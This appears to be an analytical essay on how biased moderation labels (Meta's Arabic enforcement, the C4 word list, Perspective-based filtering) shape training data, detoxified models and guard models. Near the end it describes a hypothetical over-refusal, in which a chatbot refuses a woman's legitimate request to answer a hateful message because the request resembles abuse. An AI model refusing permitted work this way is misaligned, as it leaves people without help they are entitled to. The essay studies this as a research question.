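The most thorough outside review of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine covers May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in Jerusalem led to an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of possible bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta hired BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR interviewed employees and users and examined internal data and individual cases.

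BSR found more wrongful enforcement in Arabic than in Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. It couldn't adjust for how often posts in each language broke the rules, because nobody had that data. As with Twitter's suspensions of conservatives, a difference in enforcement alone wouldn't prove bias.

BSR's explanation of how the difference arose strengthens the case for bias. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched for violations much more actively in Arabic. Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the author's dialect. The Arabic classifiers were probably also less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because other dialects are more common. On some days Meta had up to ten times the usual number of cases, and it didn't have enough reviewers in either language.

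Meta more often failed to remove rule-breaking posts in Hebrew, because it had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR also found that Meta had left up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis, and had wrongly punished some Israeli accounts. Even so, records from that month would contain too many "violating" labels in Arabic and too few in Hebrew, so a model trained on both could learn to treat Arabic itself as a sign of danger.

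A blocklist can wrongly catch legitimate speech even without a classifier. An employee of a Meta contractor was adding terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and mistakenly put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results while many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier.

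BSR found no evidence that Meta or its employees intended to treat Palestinians worse, and called the bias unintentional. Rights groups disagreed in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), describing Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". A classifier trained on the resulting labels would learn the same errors whether or not the bias was intended.

When Meta published its final update on the review in December 2025, it had carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations (Meta, 2025). Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change.

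Meta also decided against BSR's recommendation to track how much hate speech targeted particular groups, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had recommended this because Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. Without such counts, it is also hard to know whether moderators miss attacks on one group more often than attacks on another.

### How often Arabic removals are wrong

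*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, cites an internal Facebook report that found moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The figure comes from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

The 77 percent figure most likely means that 77 of every 100 posts flagged as terrorist were inoffensive. Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now used it in roughly this way at a panel in June 2025, according to Digital Watch. Taken literally, it would mean that moderators flagged 77 of every 100 inoffensive posts, which would have removed most of Arabic Facebook.

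If 100 of 10,000 posts supported terrorism and moderators found them all, they would also flag 7,623 harmless posts on the literal reading, or about 335 on the likelier one. Even on the likelier reading, fewer than a quarter of the "terrorist" labels would be right, which would make them very poor training data. The AP's story doesn't give the size or date of the sample, so the figure may not describe Arabic moderation in general. There is also some doubt about who made the mistakes, because the AP attributes them to moderators, but other leaked documents attribute many false positives to AI filters.

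Facebook also reported internally that nearly half of the appealed Arabic takedowns had been mistakes. People are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all Arabic takedowns was probably lower.

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected removed posts directly from users. In May 2021, Magdy posted a form on Facebook that was shared 1,300 times and drew 588 responses in two weeks. The researchers kept 448 posts with enough detail to judge, 82% of them related to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against Facebook's published rules.

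In about 60% of their judgements, the annotators said the post broke no rule. According to the University of Edinburgh, for 53% of the posts at least seven of the ten annotators said this, and for about 30% all ten did. The remaining 47% includes posts on which the annotators were split, so it isn't the share that Facebook was right to remove.

The sample can't show how often Facebook's removals were wrong overall. The people who answered were angry about losing posts, and 93% of them called Facebook "highly biased". Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. The annotators knew only the public rules. Someone who doesn't know that a person is on Meta's list can reasonably clear a post that a reviewer had to remove, so some of the disagreement comes from secret rules rather than careless reviewing.

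The study is more informative about appeals. About 300 of the 448 users appealed, and only 16 had their account restrictions lifted. Users who quickly got their posts back had less reason to fill in the form, which may explain part of the gap between this result and Facebook's figure. But if some of the unanimously cleared posts were acceptable, the appeals process left wrong verdicts in the moderation records, and an engineer who waited for appeals to finish would still export wrong labels.

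Instead of waiting to appeal, some users evaded moderation by writing Arabic without the dots that distinguish many of its letters, an ancient style that people can read but Facebook's software couldn't. Speech disguised this way is missing from the ordinary examples used to train a classifier, whether or not it breaks a rule.

### What the same systems missed

Facebook removed too many Arabic posts but still missed dangerous ones. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, helped journalists review the leaked documents in 2021 and concluded that Facebook's AI was failing to detect terrorist content and violent hate speech in Arabic. A later ISD study, reposted by the AI Incident Database, found supporters of al-Shabaab and the Islamic State openly sharing terrorist material in Somali, Kiswahili and Arabic. They labelled many of their pages as media outlets, which can let them take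 advantage of exceptions meant for journalists.

The AP describes a similar gap in India, where Facebook's moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech broadcast by a Hindu nationalist group, because the company lacked moderators and filters that could understand Hindi and Bengali.

More recent software still has trouble with Arabic. The guard model that Sabadin and colleagues tested missed most of the implicit hate in that language. Their test wasn't about terrorist propaganda, but it is a good reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

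### Lost evidence from Syria

An armed group may film its fighters shooting prisoners and post the video as a boast. If an archivist reposts the video to help identify the killers, both copies have the same hash. A platform that puts the hash on a matching list will find both copies and may remove the archivist's evidence along with the group's propaganda.

The AP reports that whole archives of the Syrian civil war have disappeared from Facebook. Syrian journalists and activists also complained that supporters of President Bashar al-Assad were reporting dissidents' posts in large numbers. The AP doesn't say how many videos were lost, or how many posts were removed because of matching, classifiers or organised reporting. Eidelman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, says dozens of Tunisian, Syrian and Palestinian activists and journalists complained that Facebook had deactivated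 their accounts under its rule against praising terrorist groups. They had been covering human rights abuses and air strikes on civilians.

Automation makes the loss of video evidence harder to prevent. EFF, Syrian Archive, and Witness, three groups that work on digital rights and preserving video evidence, explain that software often flags extremist content before any user sees it. If the platform then removes the video and the person who filmed it has no copy, outsiders have nothing to archive. BSR recommended that Meta find ways to store content that could help victims in legal proceedings, even where no law requires it.

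### Why platforms prefer broad rules

Meta's first argument for broad rules is that US law bars companies from providing "material support" to organisations that the US government designates as foreign terrorist groups. BSR accepts that Meta must comply but notes that such designations around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Palestinians are particularly affected because Hamas, a banned organisation, is also a governing authority in Gaza, and Meta's rules made no exception for praising something it did as a government.

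It is less clear how much ordinary speech the law obliges a platform to remove. BSR recommended that Meta fund public research on this, but according to Lawfare, Meta declined and said it would rely on its own lawyers. Critics therefore can't tell which removals Meta considers legally required and which it chooses to make. SMEX, a digital-rights group, also objects that Meta still won't publish its lists of banned organisations and phrases.

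Scale is another reason. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and simple rules are easier to apply quickly and consistently than rules that require judging context. Meta told the Board that first checking whether each use of "shaheed" had a permitted purpose would need much more human review and cause more errors.

Broad rules can also make sense when missing a dangerous post would do far more harm than removing an acceptable one. Let W be the harm from a wrongful removal and M the harm from a missed violation. Removing a post does less expected harm than keeping it when the probability that it breaks the rules is above

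threshold = W ÷ (W + M)

If missing a post that incites an attack does nine times as much harm as wrongly removing a post, a platform should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of inciting an attack. Removing posts with a 20% chance would then be a reasonable precaution, but they would be bad training examples of "incitement" because the label would be false for four out of five of them.

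Fatafta said at the 2025 panel that Meta had lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic content from 85% to 25% during crises. If that is accurate, and if a score of 25% means a 25% chance that a post breaks the rules, about three in four posts just above the lower threshold would be acceptable. The claim is weaker evidence than BSR's findings because it comes from a panel discussion rather than a published document.

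Critics answer that platforms overestimate the harm of missed posts and underestimate the harm of wrongful removals. The Board found no research showing that the use of "shaheed" causes violence, although some attackers had expressed a desire for martyrdom. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, opposed the change, arguing that it would let prohibited content remain online. The Board's majority replied that Meta's other rules would still cover glorification and incitement. The majority also warned that removing discussion of terrorism can hinder efforts to oppose it.

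The case for acting quickly on little evidence seems strong when a video calls for an attack that day. It is much weaker when a post merely contains a common religious word, because many removals will certainly be wrong and the harm prevented is speculative.

### Whether the mistakes became training data

Meta says it uses reviewers' labels to train its classifiers and to improve the lists of content it matches posts against. Reviewers also record which policy a post broke, so the software can learn to recognise support for terrorism specifically. Meta sends difficult cases to reviewers to improve its software. Ambiguous posts about banned groups are probably common among these cases, so reviewers' mistakes on them could have a disproportionate effect on the software.

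These are general statements about Meta's systems, and they don't establish what happened to any particular set of wrong verdicts.

| Mistake | Did it train a classifier? | Did it train a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Removals under the old "shaheed" rule | Probably, from Meta's general statement | No public evidence |
| Arabic errors in May 2021 | BSR considers it likely | No public evidence |
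| The leaked 77% of flags | Possible where reviewers made the decision | No public evidence |
| The block on #AlAqsa | Unlikely, since it was an entry on a blocklist | No public evidence |
| Lost Syrian archives | Unknown, though some files may have entered matching lists | No public evidence |

BSR made the most direct judgement, writing that the training data for the Arabic classifiers "likely reproduces the errors of human reviewers" who lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge. BSR had access to internal data, but it presented this as a likely cause for Meta to investigate and didn't report testing it by retraining a classifier on corrected labels.

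The old "shaheed" removals could cause problems for longer. Many were correct when reviewers made them but became wrong when Meta changed the rule in 2024. A classifier trained on those records would keep applying the old rule. Meta could prevent this by relabelling the records or leaving them out of the training data, but it doesn't mention doing either in its response to the Board.

The evidence about language models is weaker. The models that Meta now uses as moderators reportedly learned from reviewers' past decisions, but the reports don't mention Arabic or terrorism. Wisniak warns that if a widely used language model treats posts about Palestine as terrorist content, every platform that builds on it could inherit the error. Wisniak cites the Board's opinion on "shaheed" to show that such posts are over-labelled. That opinion is good evidence about removals on Facebook and Instagram,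 but the Board didn't test a language model.

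## What models lose when flagged text is left out

Developers can use abuse labels, or classifiers trained on them, to decide which text to leave out of pretraining, so the labels can affect a language model that isn't trained on them directly. Researchers have tested this by training models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus. The models trained on filtered text wrote less toxic text, but they were worse at predicting text by and about minority groups and at recognising abuse.

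These experiments provide stronger evidence than an audit of a finished model, because the researchers controlled each model's training data. The main experiments filtered text with Perspective, which was trained on paid raters' labels, so they don't test the effect of a platform's own moderation decisions.

### Two ways for a post to go missing

A post may be missing from a corpus because the platform deleted it before anyone copied it, or because a developer's filter dropped it. If the developer publishes the filter, anyone with the original crawl can run it again and inspect what it dropped. Outsiders can't inspect the platform's deletions in this way, because only the platform knows what it deleted.

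Platform moderation and a developer's filter can both remove the same kind of text. If a platform removes 10% of the posts written in some dialect, and the filter then drops 20% of the rest, the model trains on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the original posts. A researcher who studied only the filter would find a loss of 20% instead of the full 28%.

### How a filter works

A pretraining filter is a short algorithm:

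1. Give each document a score for how toxic it is likely to be.
2. Compare the score with a threshold.
3. Drop the document if its score is above the threshold, and otherwise keep it.

The simplest filter is a word list, which scores a document 1 if any listed word appears and 0 if none does. A document is usually a whole web page, so a single listed word can cause thousands of other words to be left out.

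The threshold determines how much text is kept. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) both used Perspective to filter C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages.

| Drop documents that score above | Share of C4 kept by Longpre and colleagues | Share kept by Welbl and colleagues |
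|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | |
| 0.9 | 95% | |
| 0.7 | 86% | |
| 0.5 | 76% | |
| 0.3 | 61% | |
| 0.2 | | 85% |
| 0.1 | | 57% |
| 0.05 | | 22% |

The two columns give inconsistent figures for how much text a given threshold removes. Welbl and colleagues kept more text at 0.2 than Longpre and colleagues kept at 0.3, and they report that only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or higher, whereas Longpre and colleagues lost 24% at that threshold. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that still contained pages with swear words and slurs, but those pages were only about 8% of the total, too few to explain the whole gap. The rest may come from a different version of Perspective or a different way of scoring long pages. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how much text a developer removed.

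A filter also changes the mix of the text that remains. Suppose text in a certain dialect makes up 1% of a corpus, and the filter drops 20% of it but only 5% of everything else. The dialect's new share is

s × (1 − d) ÷ [s × (1 − d) + (1 − s) × (1 − e)]

where s is its old share, d is the fraction of dialect text that the filter drops, and e is the fraction of other text that it drops. In this case,

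0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84%

The dialect has lost about a sixth of its share. If the filter had dropped 20% of everything, the share would have stayed at 1%, though the model would still have had less of the dialect to learn from. The amount matters most for languages that are already scarce. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and just 600,000 of Javanese. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.)

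### The word list behind C4

C4 is a dataset drawn from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It leaves out every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude queries. Models trained on C4 include Google's T5.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without the word list and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but those pages contained 21% of the tokens. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and kept pages about 430.

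A word list tends to remove long articles and stories more often than short ones, even when they are no ruder word for word, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words are scattered at random, a page of 400 words has a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a page of 1,400 words has a 13% chance.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

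The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual. By that standard, most of the removals were what the list's users wanted. The pages removed by mistake included some about same-sex marriage, the kind of harmless use that Dixon and colleagues' classifier was trained on too few examples of.

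The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, as classified by the kind of software researchers have used to detect dialect in tweets. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus.

African American English was already scarce in the corpus before the word list was applied. If the surviving 0.07% is 58% of what was there before, the dialect originally made up about 0.12% of the pages. The list cut that share by more than a third, but a developer who dropped it would still have very little of the dialect.

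The dialect figures are also less certain than they look. The software that classified the pages by dialect was trained on tweets, and few people write web pages the way they tweet. As with tweets, the software may also classify a page as African American English because it contains a word on the list, which would make the gap between dialects look larger than it is.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text, but five years later *Reflections and New Directions* still described such lists as a popular method.

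### Models trained on the remaining text

Removing text from a corpus doesn't necessarily harm a model, which may learn enough from what is left. To find out, Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and others of the same size on the three filtered versions. (A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

The filter made the models' writing less toxic, as intended. The researchers had each model write 25 short texts without a prompt and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective. This happened 16% of the time for the ordinary model and 4% for the one trained with the strictest filter. With toxic prompts, the rate fell from 87% to 41%. Human raters also found the filtered models' writing less toxic, so the improvement wasn't limited to Perspective's scores.

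The researchers measured the effect of filtering by its change in loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the words that actually come next in a text. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic pages, so the filtered model gave each token about 84% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. On the most toxic pages, loss rose by 0.9, and the figure was about 41%. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

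Some of this loss may come from training on less text, since the strictest filter kept only 22% of C4. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would separate the effect of filtering from that of having less text. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that their models had memorised the smaller corpora, which makes the amount of text a less likely explanation.

Loss rose more for some groups' text than for others. The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss under the ordinary model and the largest increase after filtering. The ordinary model already predicted tweets in African American English much less well than White-aligned tweets, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering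 widened the gap.

Welbl and colleagues warn that loss can hide a great deal of bias. They proved this for a different kind of filter, one that blocks a finished model's outputs. If such a filter lets through at least a fraction ε of the outputs, then for texts of n tokens it can raise the loss per token by no more than

−ln(ε) ÷ n

With a minimum acceptance rate of 10% and texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.023. A filter could block everything the model wrote about actresses and hardly change the measured loss. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but bias may still be present when the gap is small.

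The models differed only in their training text, so the experiment shows that filtering with Perspective caused the uneven losses. Perspective's mistakes may be responsible, but real differences in how often the texts were abusive could also have contributed. Separating the two would require training another model on text filtered using labels that fluent speakers of the dialect had corrected.

### Detoxifying a finished model

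Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) came closer to ruling out real differences in abuse in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They made an already pretrained GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, all using labelled comments from Civil Comments. The first was further training on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generated text. The third, GeDi, combined the model's predictions with those of a smaller model, and the fourth generated ten texts and kept the least toxic.

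The researchers tested the models on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and on versions of the same tweets in African American English. Each pair meant the same thing, so differences in subject couldn't explain differences in the results. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Every method they tested this way raised perplexity more for African American English than for White-aligned English. PPLM also multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for ordinary White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

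With every method, stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English. Under the strongest GeDi setting in the comparison, it was almost 400 times as high, though that setting is too extreme for anyone to want to use the resulting model.

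In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the start of a tweet about confronting a man for disrespecting a woman. When the prompt was in White-aligned English, the PPLM version of the model continued the tweet by writing about getting the man to leave. When it was in African American English, the same model wrote about heaven and somebody from Michigan. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models with ordinary GPT-2 and found that the detoxified models strayed from the subject more often when the prompt was in African American English.

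Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, in which raters had marked the dialect and identity words as toxic too often. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with better labels. Another possible cause is that GPT-2's original training data contained less African American English, so the model handled the dialect less well and any further training could easily make it worse.

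### Less toxic, and worse at recognising toxicity

A model that has read little abuse may also struggle to recognise it. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text, then fine-tuned them to identify toxic or hateful statements. The models trained with the strictest toxicity filters produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. On every dataset, a model trained with an "inverse" filter, which removes the *least* toxic pages, identified toxicity best.

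Welbl and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. A toxicity classifier built on their most strictly filtered model scored 0.73 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.78 for one built on the ordinary model.

This trade-off is awkward for a company that builds both a chatbot and a moderation tool from one pretrained model. Strict filtering would help the chatbot avoid abusive language but make the moderation tool worse at detecting it. Fine-tuning the tool on more examples of abuse may not fix this, because Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on such examples, and the models pretrained on strictly filtered text still detected abuse less well.

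Toxicity filters also affected tasks unrelated to abuse. Average scores on a broad set of question-answering tests fell by 2.0% when the researchers dropped pages with toxicity scores above 0.5, and by 2.7% when they lowered the threshold to 0.3. They suggest that the smaller amount of text may explain the decline, but another of their results counts against this and indicates that it also matters which pages are dropped. A filter that removed "low-quality" pages, meaning pages unlike Wikipedia and books, kept slightly less of the corpus than the toxicity filter at 0.5 (73% compared with 76%), yet it *raised* the average score by 1.2%.

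One reason may be that toxic text isn't always low in quality. When Longpre and colleagues compared the sources in the Pile, a large public corpus, books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content, but also high predicted quality. A strict toxicity filter will therefore remove novels as well as forum insults.

### What developers filter now

Toxicity filters were fairly uncommon even before 2023. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known language models, from BERT to LLaMA, and record a toxicity filter for only four. T5 used the word list, and LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model, used classifiers that Google called "safety discriminators". Chinchilla used SafeSearch, which hides explicit results in Google's search engine, and BLOOM used simple rules. The researchers also complained that the makers of the most prominent models no longer documented how they chose their text.

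Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, call the removal of toxic text a common practice. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed research that used or studied Perspective and found 29 papers that had filtered training data with it. They name Google, DeepMind and Cohere as companies that report such filtering, but for Google and DeepMind they cite the experiments by Longpre and Welbl, which are good evidence of what filters do but not of what any product contains. None of these papers identifies the filter or threshold used for a leading model released in 2025 or 2026.

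Anyone who filters with Perspective will need a replacement when it closes at the end of 2026. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it may well repeat some of Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities and says the model scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, so a developer who ran the same filter a year later might get a different corpus.

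### What disappears from political debate

A toxicity filter can thin out more than dialect. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) examines how removing toxic tweets would change what people appear to be talking about. The paper studies moderation rather than training, but it uses the same procedure as a pretraining filter, scoring every text with Perspective and dropping those above a threshold.

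They started with 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users. Software turned each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then measured how far the whole cloud of tweets changed when they removed the toxic ones. Their measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, is

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

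where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings before and after the removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely the tweets are spread around those averages, and Σ is the mean of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term grows when the average tweet changes, and the second when the spread changes.

Removing tweets that scored above 0.8 took out 3% of the sample and changed the cloud about as much as deleting four of the 67 topics at random, which took out 6%. Removing the same number of tweets at random had almost no effect. About 96% of the change came from a smaller spread, meaning the remaining tweets were more alike. The topics that lost the most included insults against politicians, racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement.

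To test whether the measure was only detecting the loss of swear words, the researchers removed from the embeddings the differences between toxic tweets and polite rewordings of them. The change became smaller but was still substantial, so some of it came from what people were discussing.

The comparison with four topics means that the overall change was of similar size, not that four subjects disappeared. The sample was also missing some tweets before it was filtered. The researchers could collect tweets from only 432,882 of its 498,901 users, those whose accounts were still active in early 2022, and Twitter may have suspended some of the others. Their results describe the effect of filtering on top of whatever Twitter had already removed.

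The researchers also tested rewording toxic tweets instead of deleting them. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5, which lowered their average score from 0.71 to 0.26. Using the reworded tweets changed the cloud less than deleting the originals did. The benefit was small for the most toxic tweets, many of which contained little except an insult, and grew as the threshold was lowered.

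The paper's examples are a reason for caution. A tweet accusing the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes was rewritten to say only that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial. An obscene attack on Jews became a statement that the author has "strong feelings about this topic", with a hashtag praising Hitler left in place. A model trained on rewrites like these, which keep the subject but remove the claim, would be exposed to more text about religion and racism than one trained on a filtered corpus. But it would probably learn less about what hatred looks like, and it might learn to associate Nazi hashtags with polite conversation.

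### The case for keeping some toxic text

The simplest argument for filtering is that it reduces toxic output. Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter kept 85% of C4 but still cut the share of unprompted tests that produced a toxic text from 16% to 9%. Filtering also helps developers who release a model for anyone to download, because they can't rely on later safeguards that users may remove.

Several researchers have nevertheless found uses for the text that filters drop. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, trained a copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic web pages they could find and used it as a guide to what another model should avoid. Before the main model writes each word, the method compares the two models' probabilities for it. If the toxic model finds the word likelier, the method multiplies the main model's probability by

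e^(100 × (p − q))

where p is the main model's probability and q is the toxic model's. For a word with p = 2% and q = 4%, the multiplier is e^(−2), or about 0.14, so the word becomes much rarer.

Ordinary GPT-2 wrote something toxic 38.9% of the time on 1,225 prompts chosen because they had made every model in an earlier study do so. Further training on the least toxic pages reduced this to 11.2%, and adding the toxic guide reduced it to 5.75%. But the toxic pages were chosen using Perspective. If it wrongly flagged pages in African American English, the guide would make the main model less likely to use the dialect's words. Park and Rudzicz didn't test for this.

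Li and colleagues added toxic text to the main model's pretraining data. They trained small models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity, out of 100, of the models' continuations of difficult prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
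|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instructions to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was much more toxic than the model trained without it. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic. About ten per cent 4chan data worked best for steering, and larger amounts brought some of the toxicity back.

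Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity, as it generates text, in a direction associated with non-toxic text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little abusive text doesn't represent abuse separately from other things, so steering it away from abuse also disturbs unrelated abilities. In support, they found that simple classifiers could identify toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model whose training data included 4chan than from that of a model trained without it.

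The fairest comparison includes how much each treatment worsens the model's ordinary predictions. The 4chan model with weak steering had almost the same toxicity score as the C4 model with medium steering (20.1 and 20.4), but its loss on ordinary web text was lower, at 2.65 against 2.72. Strong steering made the 4chan model the least toxic of all, but raised its loss to 3.23, against 2.88 for the C4 model.

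The researchers also tried to trick the models into harmful answers with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance.

These results are good evidence against the assumption that cleaner training text always produces a cleaner chatbot. They are less useful for deciding whether to filter the training data of a large commercial model, because the models tested had about a billion parameters and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, a small fraction of what leading models are trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of toxic text for these models may be wrong for a larger one.

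Li and colleagues also compared their method with an older alternative to filtering, in which developers keep every page and attach its Perspective score. The model learns to tell toxic text from other text, and developers can later prompt it for non-toxic text. This approach avoids gaps in the corpus, but it trains the model on the classifier's scores, including the wrong ones.

Adding text from 4chan doesn't replace what filters wrongly remove. A forum full of deliberate abuse may help a model recognise abuse, but it won't teach the model African American English or how people discuss same-sex marriage. A more relevant experiment would be to restore the harmless pages a filter dropped, then test whether the model handles such dialects and subjects better without becoming more toxic.

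## How abuse labels shape refusals and moderation verdicts

Developers also use abuse labels after pretraining, to teach a model which requests to refuse and to build the software that checks its answers. Small experiments show that a model's judgements depend on who supplies its labels. Audits of commercial systems have found many uneven mistakes, but outsiders can't trace any of them to a platform's moderation records, and some probably have other causes.

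### From a label to a refusal

Suppose the woman from the invented thread asks a chatbot, "Help me answer a man who called my family parasites." If the chatbot refuses because her request resembles a hateful one, that is an over-refusal. Mistaken abuse labels could cause it at several points.

Developers can fine-tune a chatbot on harmful requests paired with refusals. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues note in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* that OpenAI described fine-tuning GPT-4 to refuse certain instructions. If raters labelled requests like the woman's hateful, the model would learn to refuse hers too.

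Developers can also penalise abusive answers during preference training. In a simple version, a toxicity classifier's score reduces the reward for each answer:

reward = preference score − λ × toxicity score

where λ sets how heavily toxicity counts. Say a direct answer that repeats the word "parasites" has a preference score of 0.9 and a toxicity score of 0.5, while a vague answer about staying calm scores 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the vague answer wins by 0.5 to 0.4, and training makes such answers more likely. If the classifier had correctly given the direct answer a toxicity score of 0.1, it would have won by 0.8 to 0.5.

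*Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a related penalty while fine-tuning Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, to recognise toxicity in Jigsaw's labelled comments. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model's writing more toxic, because it was learning to predict the words of the comments as well as their labels. With a penalty based on passages that Perspective had scored, the model wrote less toxic text and classified comments almost as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models worse at recognising abuse, so a penalty may be the better method. It also means that toxicity labels influence the model in two ways, since Jigsaw's raters supplied the correct answers and Perspective's scores determined the penalty.

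A guard model can block the woman's request before the chatbot reads it, or block the answer before she sees it, without changing the chatbot itself. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) treat ChatGPT as a GPT model combined with OpenAI's separate moderation service, either of which can withhold an answer. A user who gets no answer may not know which one withheld it.

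### Where guard models get their categories and examples

According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 uses a public list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry body whose working group included academics and civil society organisations. Meta didn't take the model's categories from the rules of Facebook, which it also runs. One of the 14 categories is "hate", which covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". By that definition, a friendly use of a reclaimed slur is acceptable.

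A guard model also learns from examples, which may not match the definition. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained its moderation service partly on sentences made by inserting identity words into stock phrases, much like the test sentences that Dixon and colleagues wrote at Jigsaw. The service wrongly flagged almost none of Jigsaw's sentences about seven of nine identity groups when Proebsting's team tested it. The artificial examples probably helped, but the service still wrongly flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate, and sentences about straight people at 1.8 times.

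Many of the other labels come from people hired to produce them. Wisniak cites a 2023 TIME investigation that found OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. These workers can make the same mistakes as other paid raters, but their labels are not moderation records.

### Experiments that change the text or the raters

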